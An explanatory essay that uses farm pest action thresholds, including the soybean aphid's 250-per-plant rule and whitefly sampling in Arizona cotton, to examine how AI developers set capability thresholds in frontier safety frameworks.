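# Setting AI capability thresholds with lessons from pest action thresholds

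## What an action threshold is, on a farm and in an AI company

An action threshold is the measured level of a pest at which a farmer should begin control, for example by spraying or cutting the crop early. Below that level, the farmer leaves the pest alone even though it is eating the crop. Four entomologists set out the reasoning in 1959, and farm advisers now publish thresholds for many crops and pests. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published similar rules. They set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, such as filters against misuse, limits on who may use the model, or better protection against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

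A Maryland wheat grower who finds armyworms, caterpillars that feed on cereal crops, has to choose between spraying and waiting. University of Maryland Extension, an advisory service for farmers, sets the threshold for spraying wheat at two to three larvae per foot of row, if they are shorter than three-quarters of an inch. The threshold for barley is one per foot. So a grower whose count averages one and a half small larvae per foot in both crops sprays the barley but leaves the wheat and counts again later.

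OpenAI faced a similar choice in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might meet the company's Critical cybersecurity threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes OpenAI's rules for Critical and for a lower threshold, High. A model at High needs safeguards before release, but a model at Critical needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. While the evidence about Astra was still preliminary, OpenAI announced tighter security for its research environments and wider monitoring of its models' written reasoning.

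### The 1959 proposal

DDT had made counting pests seem unnecessary. It reached farms after the Second World War, killed insects on contact and, as Warnert recounts in *50th anniversary of a great idea*, at first seemed almost magical. Growers began spraying on fixed schedules, or as insurance, whether or not a pest was present in large numbers. Some pests developed resistance. Others came back worse than before because the spray had also killed the predators and parasites that ate them. This happened to citrus growers in California's San Joaquin Valley in 1947. The DDT they used against other insects nearly wiped out the vedalia beetle, which had controlled a sap-sucking insect called the cottony cushion scale for decades. The scale then multiplied rapidly.

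In October 1959 Vernon Stern, Ray Smith, Robert van den Bosch and Kenneth Hagen, all at the University of California, proposed an alternative that they called integrated control. Growers should rely mainly on natural enemies to control the pest, count the pest in each field, and use insecticide only when the count shows that the natural enemies will soon fail to control it. The four thought modern farming was impossible without chemicals, but they gave up the aim of killing every insect. Their main example was the spotted alfalfa aphid. California growers sprayed a low dose, and only on fields where counts showed a threat. Some aphids survived, and most of the predators and parasites stayed alive by eating them.

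The National Academy of Sciences later called the article the most important on crop protection in the century, and in October 2025 the trade publisher JCS Marketing (2025) was still passing its definitions on to growers. But the idea applies more narrowly than that reputation suggests. Pedigo, Hutchins and Higley (1986) reviewed the first quarter-century of work on it in *Economic Injury Levels in Theory and Practice* and concluded that it suits pests that come and go, that someone can check for, and that can be treated after they arrive. For many plant diseases, the only remedies have to be applied before infection, so a count taken afterwards is of little use.

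### Injury level and threshold

The proposal uses two pest densities, which people have confused ever since. The economic injury level is the lowest density at which the damage that control prevents equals the cost of control. The economic threshold is a lower density at which the grower should act to keep the pest from reaching the injury level.

Stern and his colleagues defined both in words and gave no arithmetic. Pedigo and colleagues blame this for a long delay, since more than a decade passed before anyone published a calculated injury level. The formula that entomologists eventually settled on, in the version that Seiter (2018), in *Integrated Pest Management*, explains to Illinois growers, is

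EIL = C / (V × I × D × K)

C is the cost of treating one unit of the crop, such as a tree or a hectare. V is the price of the produce. I is the physical injury that one insect does, such as the amount of fruit bitten or the share of leaf eaten. D is the yield lost per unit of injury, and K is the proportion of the injury that treatment prevents. V × I × D is the money that one insect costs the grower, and multiplying this by K gives the money that treatment saves per insect. Dividing C by that saving gives the number of insects at which treatment pays for itself.

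Seiter illustrates this with an imaginary beetle that feeds on apples. Each beetle on a tree spoils 5 apples, each spoiled apple means half a pound lost, and a pound sells for $1.50. Spraying a tree costs $20 and prevents 90% of the damage. The bottom of the fraction is the amount saved per beetle, which is 1.50 × 5 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about $3.38. Dividing $20 by $3.38 gives 5.9 beetles per tree. Spraying is therefore worth the $20 when a tree has six beetles, because it saves $20.25, but not when it has five, because it saves only about $17.

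The injury level can change even if nothing about the beetle does. If apples fall to $1 a pound, it rises to about nine beetles. If the spray prevents only half the damage, it rises to nearly eleven, because a less effective spray is worth buying only when the infestation is worse. This happens on real farms too. Lygus bugs leave blotches on the occasional lima bean, and growers thought them a minor pest, but they became a serious one when the frozen-food trade began to demand near-perfect beans.

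A grower can look up C and V, but the other terms take field research, and D is the hardest to measure. Pedigo and colleagues separate injury, which is what the insect does to the plant, from damage, which is what the farmer loses. A plant can often lose some leaf with no loss of yield, and a few even yield more after light feeding, so damage begins only once injury reaches a certain level. Beyond that level, the formula assumes that damage rises in a straight line with injury. The slope of that line varies with growing conditions. Two sets of experiments on one soybean caterpillar, at the same location and with the same techniques, gave yield losses per insect that differed by a factor of two because growing conditions differed.

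Even the insect count is a proxy for injury to the crop. The same caterpillar does three-quarters of its lifetime eating in its last larval stage. Pedigo and colleagues estimated that a sample of twenty larvae of mixed ages had so far done about as much injury as three caterpillars do in their lifetimes. A count of twenty could therefore be alarming or trivial, depending on how old the larvae were.

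A grower needs to act before the pest reaches the injury level, because deciding, getting a sprayer into the field and killing the insects all take time, and the pest keeps multiplying throughout. So the economic threshold sits below the injury level. How far below depends on a forecast of how fast the pest will multiply, and in 1986 Pedigo and colleagues wrote that people had only ever estimated economic thresholds, never calculated one. Entomologists have since used measured population growth to set the threshold for the soybean aphid. For pests that move unpredictably between fields, Seiter reports that the usual practice is to take an arbitrary share of the injury level, commonly 75%, which would mean acting at 4.4 beetles on the apple tree.

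With a wider margin, the grower acts earlier, and it is more likely that weather or predators would have stopped the pest anyway. In that case the spray was a false alarm, and the grower spent money when the true danger was below the line. A wide margin protects against the opposite error, missed detection, but leads to more needless sprays.

Many thresholds are not calculated from a formula. Some pests appear too sporadically for anyone to run experiments measuring the damage they do, so advisers rely on what they have seen. The Canola Council of Canada gives 8 to 12 grasshoppers per square metre of canola as an example of such a "nominal threshold". The number may be a good one, but it tends to stay the same when the crop price or the cost of spraying changes, because neither was used to set it, and a grower can't check it by redoing the calculation.

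The formula cannot set a threshold for some pests. Seiter points out that no level of infection is tolerable with a mosquito that spreads malaria. Pedigo and colleagues think it virtually impossible to put an economic limit on controlling most medical pests, because V would have to be the price of a human life. Even for field crops, University of Maryland Extension lists no threshold for noxious weeds and tells growers to eliminate them all.

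### Frontier safety frameworks

AI developers write thresholds for harms that are closer to malaria than to spoiled apples. The thresholds appear in frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. A framework is a company's published policy on which abilities it considers dangerous, how it will test for them and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, and nine of those policies included capability thresholds.

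An AI company starts with a threat model, a plausible route from the AI system to a catastrophe. The most common threat models in METR's survey are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. The company then asks what a model would have to be able to do to make the route possible. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its thresholds, which the company calls critical capability levels, as the minimal set of capabilities that a model needs to cause severe harm by one of the foreseeable routes. A company's tests for these capabilities have to include elicitation, a serious effort to draw out everything the model can do, because a careless test can miss dangerous capabilities. If the model has reached the threshold, the company adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Nine of the twelve policies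 include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares capability thresholds with two alternatives. A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This is easy to measure, but it is a weak indicator of what the model can do, and better methods now produce dangerous abilities with less computation. A risk threshold caps the probability and severity of harm, which is what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate these reliably for AI. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two, and the Forum found that they are the most widely used.

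A risk threshold is like a limit on the money a grower is prepared to lose, and a capability threshold is like the number of beetles on the tree. Growers use the injury-level formula to convert the first into the second. AI developers have no accepted formula for that step, partly because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, there is little historical data and the failures could be of kinds nobody has seen before.

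OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, both of which came up in the Astra case. High, in the wording that METR quotes, covers abilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Critical covers abilities that bring a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Google DeepMind's framework has a rough equivalent of the economic threshold for a crop. It sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level, so that a model should trigger the alert before it can reach the dangerous level between one full assessment and the next.

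The third is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One of its thresholds is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. For each threshold, the policy lists safeguards that Anthropic plans for itself and more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to adopt alone. The first version was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

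All these definitions use words rather than numbers. "Significantly" has no unit, and Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. An entomologist would probably call these nominal thresholds, though the grasshopper number is at least based on many seasons of experience with the pest.

### Four questions for every threshold

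To judge whether the two kinds of threshold share more than a name, we can ask the same four questions in every case. The first is how the number was derived. It may come from measured damage, a decision about how much harm is tolerable, or the judgement of experienced people, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

Growers and developers both measure imprecisely. A grower's count varies with the stretch of row sampled and the age of the larvae. A developer's test result varies with the effort that went into elicitation, and it only indirectly measures what the developer is worried about, which is what a malicious person could do with the model in the world.

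False alarms and missed detections have different consequences in an orchard and in an AI company, and those consequences may fall on different people. In the orchard, a false alarm costs the grower $20 a tree, and the spray may also harm the beetle's natural enemies. If the grower misses an infestation, some apples are lost. In an AI company, a false alarm may hold back a useful model, while a missed detection may mostly harm people outside the company.

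A threshold needs revising when the conditions that justified it change. An apple grower can recalculate the threshold whenever the price changes. AI developers also revise their own thresholds often. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers there to publish a framework describing how they define and assess their thresholds, but lets each developer choose them.

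## Deriving the soybean aphid threshold from field trials

The soybean aphid is a sap-sucking insect from Asia that entomologists first confirmed in North America in August 2000. Three years later it broke out across most of the northern soybean states. Advisers there now tell growers to spray when there are an average of 250 aphids per plant, at least 80% of plants have aphids, and the numbers are still rising. *Economic Threshold for Soybean Aphid* (Ragsdale, McCornack and colleagues, 2007) gives the trials, equations and prices behind that rule, so anyone can redo the calculation and see which parts matter.

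### Measuring the yield loss

The team ran 19 field experiments in six states between 2003 and 2005. Nine were in Minnesota and six in Iowa, with one each in Michigan, Nebraska, North Dakota and Wisconsin.

A plant that has carried 200 aphids for a month is in worse shape than one that reached 200 yesterday, so the team measured exposure in aphid-days rather than by a single count. One aphid on a plant for one day is one aphid-day, and 100 aphids for ten days make 1,000. In each experiment they let different plots reach different totals, from 2,000 to 16,000 aphid-days, before spraying to stop further exposure. They sprayed one group of plots early to keep it nearly free of aphids, and left another unsprayed all season. At harvest they compared each plot with the plots that had the least exposure in the same experiment. This let them pool results from states with different soils, weather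 and soybean varieties.

Yield fell by 6.88% for every 10,000 aphid-days (95% confidence interval 5.94% to 7.82%). A straight line fitted the results reasonably well, and exposure explained about two-thirds of the variation in relative yield. The slope of this line replaces both I (the injury per insect) and D (the yield lost per unit of injury) in the injury-level formula, so the team didn't have to measure how much sap an aphid drinks.

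### From yield loss to 250 aphids

On a farm in the middle of the range that Ragsdale and colleagues considered, spraying costs $9.92 an acre, and an acre yields 40 bushels of soybeans (about 27 kilograms each) that sell for $6 a bushel. The crop is worth $240 an acre, so spraying costs 4.1% of that value. According to the fitted line, plants lose 4.1% of their yield after about 5,800 aphid-days, which is the injury level expressed as exposure.

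Few growers will visit a field every week to add up aphid-days, so the team converted the total into a count they could make in one day. The team assumed that the population starts at one aphid per plant and grows by the same percentage every day, which averaged 13.8% in the unsprayed plots. At that rate, most of the aphid-days are recent, and the running total stays at about 8.2 times the latest count. The injury level for the mid-range farm is then 704 aphids per plant.

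The last step allows a week for arranging the spray. A population growing 13.8% a day increases by a factor of 2.47 in seven days, so the grower has to act at 285 aphids (704 divided by 2.47).

Ragsdale and colleagues repeated the calculation for 36 combinations of spraying cost, crop price and yield. On average the injury level was 5,563 aphid-days, or 674 aphids per plant, and the threshold was

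674 / 1.138⁷ = 674 / 2.47 = 273 aphids per plant

The thresholds for individual combinations ran from 111 to 567. The paper gives the average as 273 plus or minus 38, but the 38 reflects only the spread of costs, prices and yields that the team chose to include, not uncertainty about the aphids. By itself, the confidence interval on the yield loss would put the average threshold anywhere from about 240 to 316.

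The paper is inconsistent about the growth rate. Its text gives 6.8 days as the average doubling time used in the conversion, but a population growing at 13.8% a day doubles in 5.4 days. Both figures come from the same 19 experiments, in which doubling times ranged from 2.7 to 13.4 days, and averaging doubling times gives slow-growing populations more weight than averaging growth rates does. Using the slower rate in only the last step raises the threshold to about 330. But the earlier step, which converts aphid-days to a count, also depends on the growth rate. Using the slower rate in both steps gives an injury level of about 540 and a threshold of about 265, which is close to the published figure.

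The fastest and slowest populations in the study would give similar thresholds, about 210 and 195, because the growth rate has opposite effects in the two steps. A fast-growing population leaves the grower less time to act, but it also reaches a higher count before it has done the same harm. So the threshold is much less sensitive to the growth rate than the seven-day step alone would suggest.

The threshold of 250 came before the figure of 273, although Seiter describes it as 273 rounded down for convenience. Entomologists agreed on 250 after the 2003 outbreak, using six of the 19 experiments, and *Environmental Consequences of Invasive Species* dates its spread among growers from 2004. When the full set of trials gave 273, the older figure was within the margin of error and they kept it. Varenhorst, Dunbar and Bachmann point out in *Why the 250 Threshold is Still Appropriate for Soybean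 Aphids* that 250 was also easier to remember.

### A higher price or a weaker insecticide

The 2007 equations omit K, the proportion of injury that treatment prevents, which amounts to assuming that a spray stops all further loss. That was a fair approximation at the time. The team sprayed with lambda-cyhalothrin, a pyrethroid insecticide, and in 13 of the 19 experiments a single application was enough to keep the cleanest plots under control.

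Dividing the cost of spraying by K puts K back into the calculation. The table shows the results for the mid-range farm, assuming that an insecticide that kills half as many aphids prevents half as much loss.

| Soybean price | Loss prevented by the spray | Injury level (aphids per plant) | Threshold, seven days earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 a bushel | all | 704 | 285 |
| $12 a bushel | all | about 340 | about 140 |
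| $6 a bushel | half | about 1,430 | about 580 |
| $12 a bushel | half | 704 | 285 |

Doubling the soybean price halves the threshold, because the spray then costs only 2.1% of the crop's value. Halving K doubles the threshold, because the grower still pays $9.92 an acre but gets half the protection. The aphids then have to threaten 8.3% of the crop before the spray covers its cost.

The third row shows when this particular spray is worth buying, and is not advice to wait for 580 aphids. If the spray kills half of 580 aphids, 290 survive, which is more than the original threshold. At the average growth rate, they are back to 580 in five or six days. An effective insecticide at the same price would pay for itself from 285 aphids. Even at twice the price, it would break even at the same point as the weak one and leave far fewer survivors. So when K falls, the sensible response is to look for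 a different treatment. As K approaches zero, the calculated threshold rises without limit, so no infestation is bad enough to justify that product, even though the aphids are still reducing the yield.

### The dispute over lower thresholds

Ragsdale and colleagues had assumed soybean prices between $5.50 and $6.50 a bushel. By July 2008, entomologists at Iowa State University were answering questions about much higher prices. Tollefson, O'Neal and Rice (2008), in *Reviewing Decision Thresholds for Pest Insect Control*, reported that Ragsdale had recalculated the injury level for $15 soybeans and got 452 aphids per plant. They don't show the calculation, and with the costs and yield they list, the 2007 equations give only about 160. They still advised growers to spray at 250.

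Others repeated the calculation with later prices. Kelley Tilmon, a soybean specialist at South Dakota State University, put the injury level at around 450 aphids, according to *Soybean Aphid Thresholds* (2013). At that level, a grower who waited for 250 aphids would have three or four days to spray instead of seven. Varenhorst, Dunbar and Bachmann compared six insecticide treatments using 2016 figures, with soybeans at $10.01 a bushel. Their thresholds ranged from 113 to 243 aphids, all below the number their university recommends.

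Some of the proposed thresholds were far lower. Ragsdale and colleagues attribute a threshold of three aphids per plant to *A Bioeconomic Model of the Soybean Aphid Treatment Decision in Soybeans* (Olson and Badibanga, 2005). The model used growth rates from the laboratory, where aphids have ideal temperatures and no predators and can double in about a day and a half. At that rate, three aphids become 674 in less than two weeks. At the average rate in the field trials, they take six weeks, and something may check their growth before then.

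Field trials supported the entomologists who defended the threshold of 250 aphids. Tilmon, Fuller and Draper (2007) tested several thresholds at three places in South Dakota in 2006, and plots sprayed at 250 aphids yielded as much as plots sprayed at 0, 10 or 100. Tollefson and colleagues report that in Iowa, spraying at 250 raised yields in 2005 and 2007 compared with not spraying. Plots sprayed at much lower counts needed several applications and did no better. In 2006 the Iowa aphids never reached 250, and spraying did not affect yield.

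Defenders of the threshold of 250 aphids per plant also argued from the damage boundary, the lowest level of injury that causes a measurable loss. Varenhorst, Dunbar and Bachmann put it at about 485 aphids per plant and conclude that an injury level below that has no practical value. In *The economics of soybean aphid*, Hodgson published a statement in July 2016 that entomologists at ten universities had helped write. It called recalculating the threshold from prices alone "faulty logic", because the biology had not changed, and recommended treating 250 as fixed.

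I find this argument weaker than the trials. A loss can be too small to measure in a field experiment and still be worth preventing. Ragsdale and colleagues acknowledge that none of their 19 experiments could detect a difference of about one bushel an acre. At $12 a bushel, one bushel is worth more than the $9.92 spray. The straight line they fitted also implies that even low exposures cause some loss, with no safe level below them. When crop prices are high, the same amount of feeding costs the grower more, which is why the formula includes the price. *Manage insecticide use for soybean aphids carefully*, by Minnesota entomologists, points out that insects don't eat more when prices are high, but that doesn't help the argument.

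The better reason for keeping the threshold at 250 aphids per plant is that lower counts are poor predictors of later injury. Plants with 100 aphids have had only 15% of the exposure that makes up the average injury level. Ragsdale and colleagues calculate that the other 85% would take another 14 days at average aphid population growth, during which rain, disease or predators may end the infestation. A grower who sprays at 100 pays to treat many fields that would have recovered without it. Spraying also kills the predators, and every extra application favours aphids that can survive the insecticide.

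Keeping the threshold fixed gives growers less time to act when soybean prices rise. On the mid-range farm with $12 soybeans, 250 aphids would grow to the calculated injury level of 340 in two or three days, instead of the week the threshold was meant to provide.

### Resistance and the current advice

Pyrethroids controlled the aphid well until about 2014, when growers and researchers in Minnesota began to see many more aphids survive spraying. Laboratory tests on aphids from the field confirmed resistance. Peltier, Yang and Koch (2026), in *Strategic Farming*, describe a late-planted trial at Rosemount, Minnesota, that Koch's laboratory sprayed in 2025, when the plants had only 60 aphids each. A week later, plants had more than 100 aphids each in both the unsprayed plots and those sprayed with Warrior II, a pyrethroid with the same active ingredient that the threshold trials had used. The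 unsprayed population then declined, probably because of natural enemies, while the population in the Warrior II plots passed 300 per plant in the second week and 400 in the third.

This was one trial, and the team didn't establish that the loss of predators caused the increase. But K can't represent this result, because K ranges from no benefit to complete control and these plots ended up worse than if they hadn't been sprayed. The trial also illustrates the risk of acting early, since the field was well below the threshold at 60 aphids and stayed there when left alone.

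Resistance has changed the recommended insecticide and left the threshold where it was. Koch, Knodel and colleagues (2025), in *Management of Pyrethroid-resistant Soybean Aphids*, give joint advice for Minnesota, Iowa and the Dakotas:

- Check fields every seven to ten days, and spray within five to seven days of reaching 250.
- Don't use a pyrethroid for the first spray.
- Return three to five days after spraying to see whether it worked, and if it failed, switch to a different group of insecticides.

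They list spraying below the threshold among the practices that probably led to resistance. Ragsdale and colleagues had warned of this in 2007.

Koch, Hanson and colleagues (2025), in *Managing soybean aphid*, add that the seven days are an average and that growers may have less time when the weather is warm and predators are few. They suggest newer insecticides that kill aphids but spare more of their natural enemies, although these may cost more. They also warn that "retail profits, not science" may be behind some recommendations to spray earlier. Only one of the original experiments had aphid numbers peak once the pods held full-size seeds, and nobody has since developed a threshold for that late stage of the season.

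In *Soybean Aphid Populations Have Reached Economic Threshold*, Varenhorst, Rozeboom and colleagues (2026) no longer recommend pyrethroids for this pest in South Dakota. When a field reaches the threshold, they tell growers to check it again after three or four days and treat it if the aphids have persisted.

### Break-even and the most profitable choice

Economists have a more basic objection to all of these numbers, which is that a grower who sprays at the injury level only breaks even. The rule helps growers avoid sprays that lose money, but it doesn't show them which choice is most profitable.

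J. C. Headley, an agricultural economist, proposed a different definition in 1972. Talpaz and Frisbie (1975), in *An Advanced Method for Economic Threshold Determination*, quote it as the pest population that causes "incremental damage equal to the cost of preventing that damage". Because the damage is incremental, a grower who follows this definition stops adding control when the next dollar would save less than a dollar of crop. Suppose that the first $5 of insecticide on an acre saves $20 of beans, and the next $5 saves another $4. A $10 spray passes the break-even test because it saves $24, but the grower clears $14 with the full dose and $15 with half of it.

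Timing raises a similar problem. Talpaz and Frisbie argue that the cost of a spray should be compared with the future damage it prevents. The aphid calculation doesn't quite do this, because it adds up aphid-days from the beginning of the infestation. By the time there are 273 aphids per plant, about 2,200 of the 5,563 aphid-days at the injury level have already accumulated, and spraying can't undo them. Spraying then pays only if the aphids would otherwise have gone well past the injury level. Many populations would have, since those in the unsprayed plots peaked at an average of 1,262 aphids per plant, but the peaks ranged from 17 to 4,275.

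Talpaz and Frisbie tried to find the most profitable threshold for spraying against the cotton fleahopper, using 1973 records from 141 Texas cotton fields. They related each field's income, after insecticide costs, to its damage when the farmer first sprayed for the pest. For cotton 40 to 49 days old, income was highest when farmers waited until 68% of the flower buds were damaged, including those the plant had shed naturally. Most farmers had sprayed much earlier. The estimate covers one pest in one season, and the model explained only 37% of the variation in income, so it is weak evidence for the exact figure. But it shows that a profit-maximising rule need not lead to more spraying.

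For the soybean aphid, too, counting the predators a spray would kill can favour waiting. The break-even formula leaves out the value of their pest control. *Optimal control of soybean aphid in the presence of natural enemies* includes the predators in a profit-maximising model and puts that value at $84 million or more in five states in 2005.

Entomologists reply that growers can use the simpler rule. Profit-maximising models need data on how the pest, its predators and the crop will develop. Pedigo and colleagues found in 1986 that researchers had built such models for only a few crops, mainly alfalfa and cotton. Some economists doubted that the data would ever exist for most other crops, and two of them, Mumford and Norton, recommended the conventional threshold as a workable second best. Talpaz and Frisbie themselves thought that a simple rule might do no worse than a sophisticated one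 while so much of the biology was unknown.

Some evidence suggests that the simple rule caught on. In a survey that Ragsdale and colleagues cite, 66% of respondents correctly identified the 250-aphid threshold, and 84% said that checking fields was critical. *Environmental Consequences of Invasive Species* reports that the threshold increasingly replaced routine preventive spraying. But Phil Glogoza, one of the Minnesota entomologists defending the threshold, complained that some growers were still spraying unnecessarily.

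## Sampling error and needless spraying for whitefly in cotton

The 250-aphid rule works only if the grower knows roughly how many aphids the field has. A scout estimates this from a few dozen plants, which can lead to both false alarms and missed detections. Arizona cotton is a good case for studying these errors because entomologists there developed a threshold and a sampling method for the sweetpotato whitefly during an outbreak, then measured how often the method led to the right decision.

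### The Arizona outbreak

The whitefly is a sap-sucking insect that excretes a sugary liquid called honeydew, which makes cotton fibre sticky. Heavy deposits can make the crop impossible to sell. Naranjo and Ellsworth (2009), in *Fifty years of the integrated control concept*, trace the problem to a new strain that had reached the western United States by 1991. It bred faster than the local strain, fed on more kinds of plant and developed resistance more readily. It broke out across Arizona in 1992, and the next year growers cut their season short by more than 30 days to limit the damage. "We were starting from nothing in 1991," Ellsworth (2009) recalled in *50 years of the ICC & Moving AZ Forward*. Arizona had no threshold for the pest, no quick way of counting it and no insecticide that spared its predators.

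Research on injury levels pointed to 5 to 15 adults per leaf, at the cotton prices and spraying costs of the time. Field trials of candidate thresholds narrowed this to between 5 and 10. Entomologists chose 5 for Arizona, partly because they worried about sticky fibre. In California's San Joaquin Valley, where the whitefly was less of a problem, growers adopted a threshold of 10.

An early trial, described in *Action Thresholds for Whiteflies in Arizona*, showed the harm of spraying too late. Plots where spraying began at ten adults per leaf, on 22 July, needed five sprays and yielded 3,462 pounds of seed cotton an acre. Plots first sprayed on 12 August received two sprays. Their fibre was covered in honeydew and mould, and they yielded 1,719 pounds an acre, not significantly more than the 1,395 pounds from unsprayed plots. Lygus bugs, another pest, were also very abundant and affected yields,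 so the whitefly may not account for the whole difference.

### Scoring thirty leaves

Arizona growers learned a sampling method that takes about five minutes. A 2004 guide from University of Arizona Cooperative Extension has the scout turn over the fifth leaf from the top of the main stem. Counts on that leaf are a good indicator of numbers on the whole plant. The scout scores the leaf as infested if it has three or more adult whiteflies, including any that fly off. The scout checks 30 leaves this way, preferably 15 from each of two places in the field. Seventeen infested leaves, or 57%, correspond to an average of about five adults per leaf, which is the threshold for insecticides that kill adults.

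A leaf with eighty adults scores the same as a leaf with three. This throws away information, but the grower only needs to know whether the field is above the threshold. Nyrop, Binns and van der Werf (1999), in *Sampling for IPM decision making*, argue that classifying a field this way usually suits spraying decisions better than estimating its pest density.

Since 1996, scouts have also checked for nymphs, the immature whiteflies, because the newer insecticides act mainly on them. The scout examines a patch the size of a quarter on each leaf and counts it as infested if it has at least one large living nymph. Growers should use the newer insecticides when 40% to 57% of leaves are infested with adults and 40% of patches are infested with nymphs, which is equivalent to about one large nymph per patch. Requiring both signs makes false alarms less likely but missed detections more likely. Checking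 for both takes about seven minutes.

### How often thirty leaves mislead

Suppose that 40% of the leaves in a field have three or more adults. By the Extension guide's conversion table, that is about 3.2 adults per leaf, so a grower using the five-adult threshold should wait. A scout who picks 30 leaves at random will find 12 infested on average, but could find 17 or more by chance. If p is the true share of infested leaves, the probability of finding exactly k of them in the sample is

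P(k) = 30! / [k! × (30 − k)!] × pᵏ × (1 − p)³⁰⁻ᵏ

This is the binomial formula. The fraction is the number of ways to arrange k infested leaves among 30, and the rest is the probability of any one arrangement. With p = 0.4, the probabilities for 17 to 30 infested leaves add up to 0.048, so the scout has about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Now suppose that 70% of leaves are infested, which is about 7.1 adults per leaf. The grower should spray, but will miss the problem if the scout finds 16 infested leaves or fewer. Those probabilities add up to 0.040, so the chance of a missed detection is 4%. The errors are much more common in fields nearer the threshold:

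| Leaves truly infested | Adults per leaf | Correct decision | Chance of the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.2 | wait | 5% |
| 50% | 4.3 | wait | 29% |
| 60% | 5.5 | spray | 29% |
| 70% | 7.1 | spray | 4% |

As JCS Marketing noted in its account of pest sampling, growers may find this unwelcome because the count is least informative when the decision is close. But a mistake in such a field usually does little harm, because at 4.3 or 5.5 adults per leaf, spraying and waiting a few days have fairly similar results, and the scout will be back within the week.

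Sampling the field again protects well against missed detections, but it also gives more chances for a false alarm. If half the leaves stay infested and the scout takes two independent samples a few days apart, there is a 50% chance that at least one indicates a need to spray.

A large share of sprays can also be needless even when the error rate is low. Suppose that of 100 fields, 90 have 40% of their leaves infested and 10 have 70%. Sampling would lead to about 14 sprays on average, four of them in fields below the threshold. Nearly a third of the sprays would be needless, even though each field below the threshold has only a 5% chance of a false alarm. This share rises as the pest becomes rarer.

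Increasing the sample to 120 leaves while keeping the 57% cut-off lowers the false alarm rate in the half-infested field from 29% to about 9%, but it takes four times the work.

### Clumped pests and careless counting

Those calculations assume that each leaf is an independent draw from the whole field, but whiteflies cluster. If they settled at random, with an average of five per leaf, about 88% of leaves would have three or more. The figure in the Extension guide is 57%, because some leaves carry large numbers of whiteflies and many carry few or none.

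Entomologists allowed for this crowding when they set the cut-off at 17 leaves, but the scout can still be misled if one part of a field is much worse than another. Suppose the field with 40% of leaves infested has 70% infested in one half and 10% in the other, and the scout takes 15 leaves from each of two places picked at random. One time in four, both places are in the bad half, and the sample will almost certainly lead to spraying. This raises the overall chance of a false alarm from 5% to 25%. Taking more leaves from the same two places would not fix the problem, so the scout has to visit more places. UGA Extension's *Scouting SLWF in Cotton* (2026) tells Georgia scouts to choose plants at random, at least ten paces apart and 25 paces into the field.

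Scouts make mistakes as well. Adults fly when disturbed, so the Georgia guide tells scouts to turn the leaf slowly and keep their shadow off the plant. Dead nymphs can look like living ones. Such mistakes matter most near the threshold. If a scout overlooks one infested leaf in ten, a field with 60% of leaves infested looks like one with 54%, and the chance of missing it rises from 29% to 54%. A larger sample would raise that chance further, because the estimated share of infested leaves would tend to be closer to 54%.

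The threshold for nymphs is close to the lowest density that a 30-leaf sample can measure precisely. Diehl, Ellsworth and Naranjo found in *Bemisia Growth Regulators* that precision was adequate at one or more large nymphs per patch, but the recommended range for spraying started at half a nymph per patch.

Even so, Naranjo and Ellsworth report that in tests on more than 3,200 hectares of commercial cotton, the adult count led to the right decision nearly 88% of the time. The nymph count was right nearly 89% of the time. These figures depend partly on the fields, since any method looks accurate if whitefly numbers in most fields are far from the threshold.

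### Stopping early

If the first ten leaves in a sample of thirty are all infested, a scout learns little from examining the other twenty. Sequential sampling lets the scout stop as soon as it is clear whether to spray. The scout keeps a running total of infested leaves and compares it with two limits that rise with the number of leaves examined. The grower sprays if the total is at or above the upper limit and waits if it is at or below the lower one. If the total is between the limits, the scout examines another leaf.

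The limits can be derived by comparing a field with 40% of leaves infested and one with 70%. An infested leaf is 1.75 times as likely in the worse field (0.7 divided by 0.4), and a clean leaf is twice as likely in the better one (0.6 divided by 0.3). Multiplying by 1.75 for each infested leaf and dividing by 2 for each clean one shows how strongly the sample favours the worse field over the better one. For error rates of about 5%, the scout stops when the result reaches 19 to 1 in either direction. That takes six infested leaves in a row (1.75⁶ is about 29) or five clean ones (2⁵ is 32). After ten leaves, the scout can stop if eight or more are infested, or if three or fewer are.

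In either of those fields, the scout would need to sample about half as many leaves as under the fixed plan, with similar error rates. The reduction is smaller near the threshold. With 55% of leaves infested, the total can stay between the limits for a long time, so a practical plan needs a maximum number of leaves.

Naranjo, Flint and Henneberry used counts from the 1993 season to work out limits like these for thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 adults per leaf in *Progress in the Development of Sampling Plans for Bemisia tabaci*. But Arizona advisers taught growers the fixed sample of 30 leaves, after hearing from the people who would use it. When sampling takes only five minutes, having a single number to remember may help more than saving time.

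### The costs of a false alarm

A needless spray wastes insecticide and labour. Sterling, Hartstack and Dean, in *Toward Comprehensive Economic Thresholds for Crop Management*, also count later costs, including resistance, harm to health and the return of the pest after the spray has killed its natural enemies. They call any spray that costs more than it saves a "treatment error", so a spray can be an error even if it kills every pest in the field.

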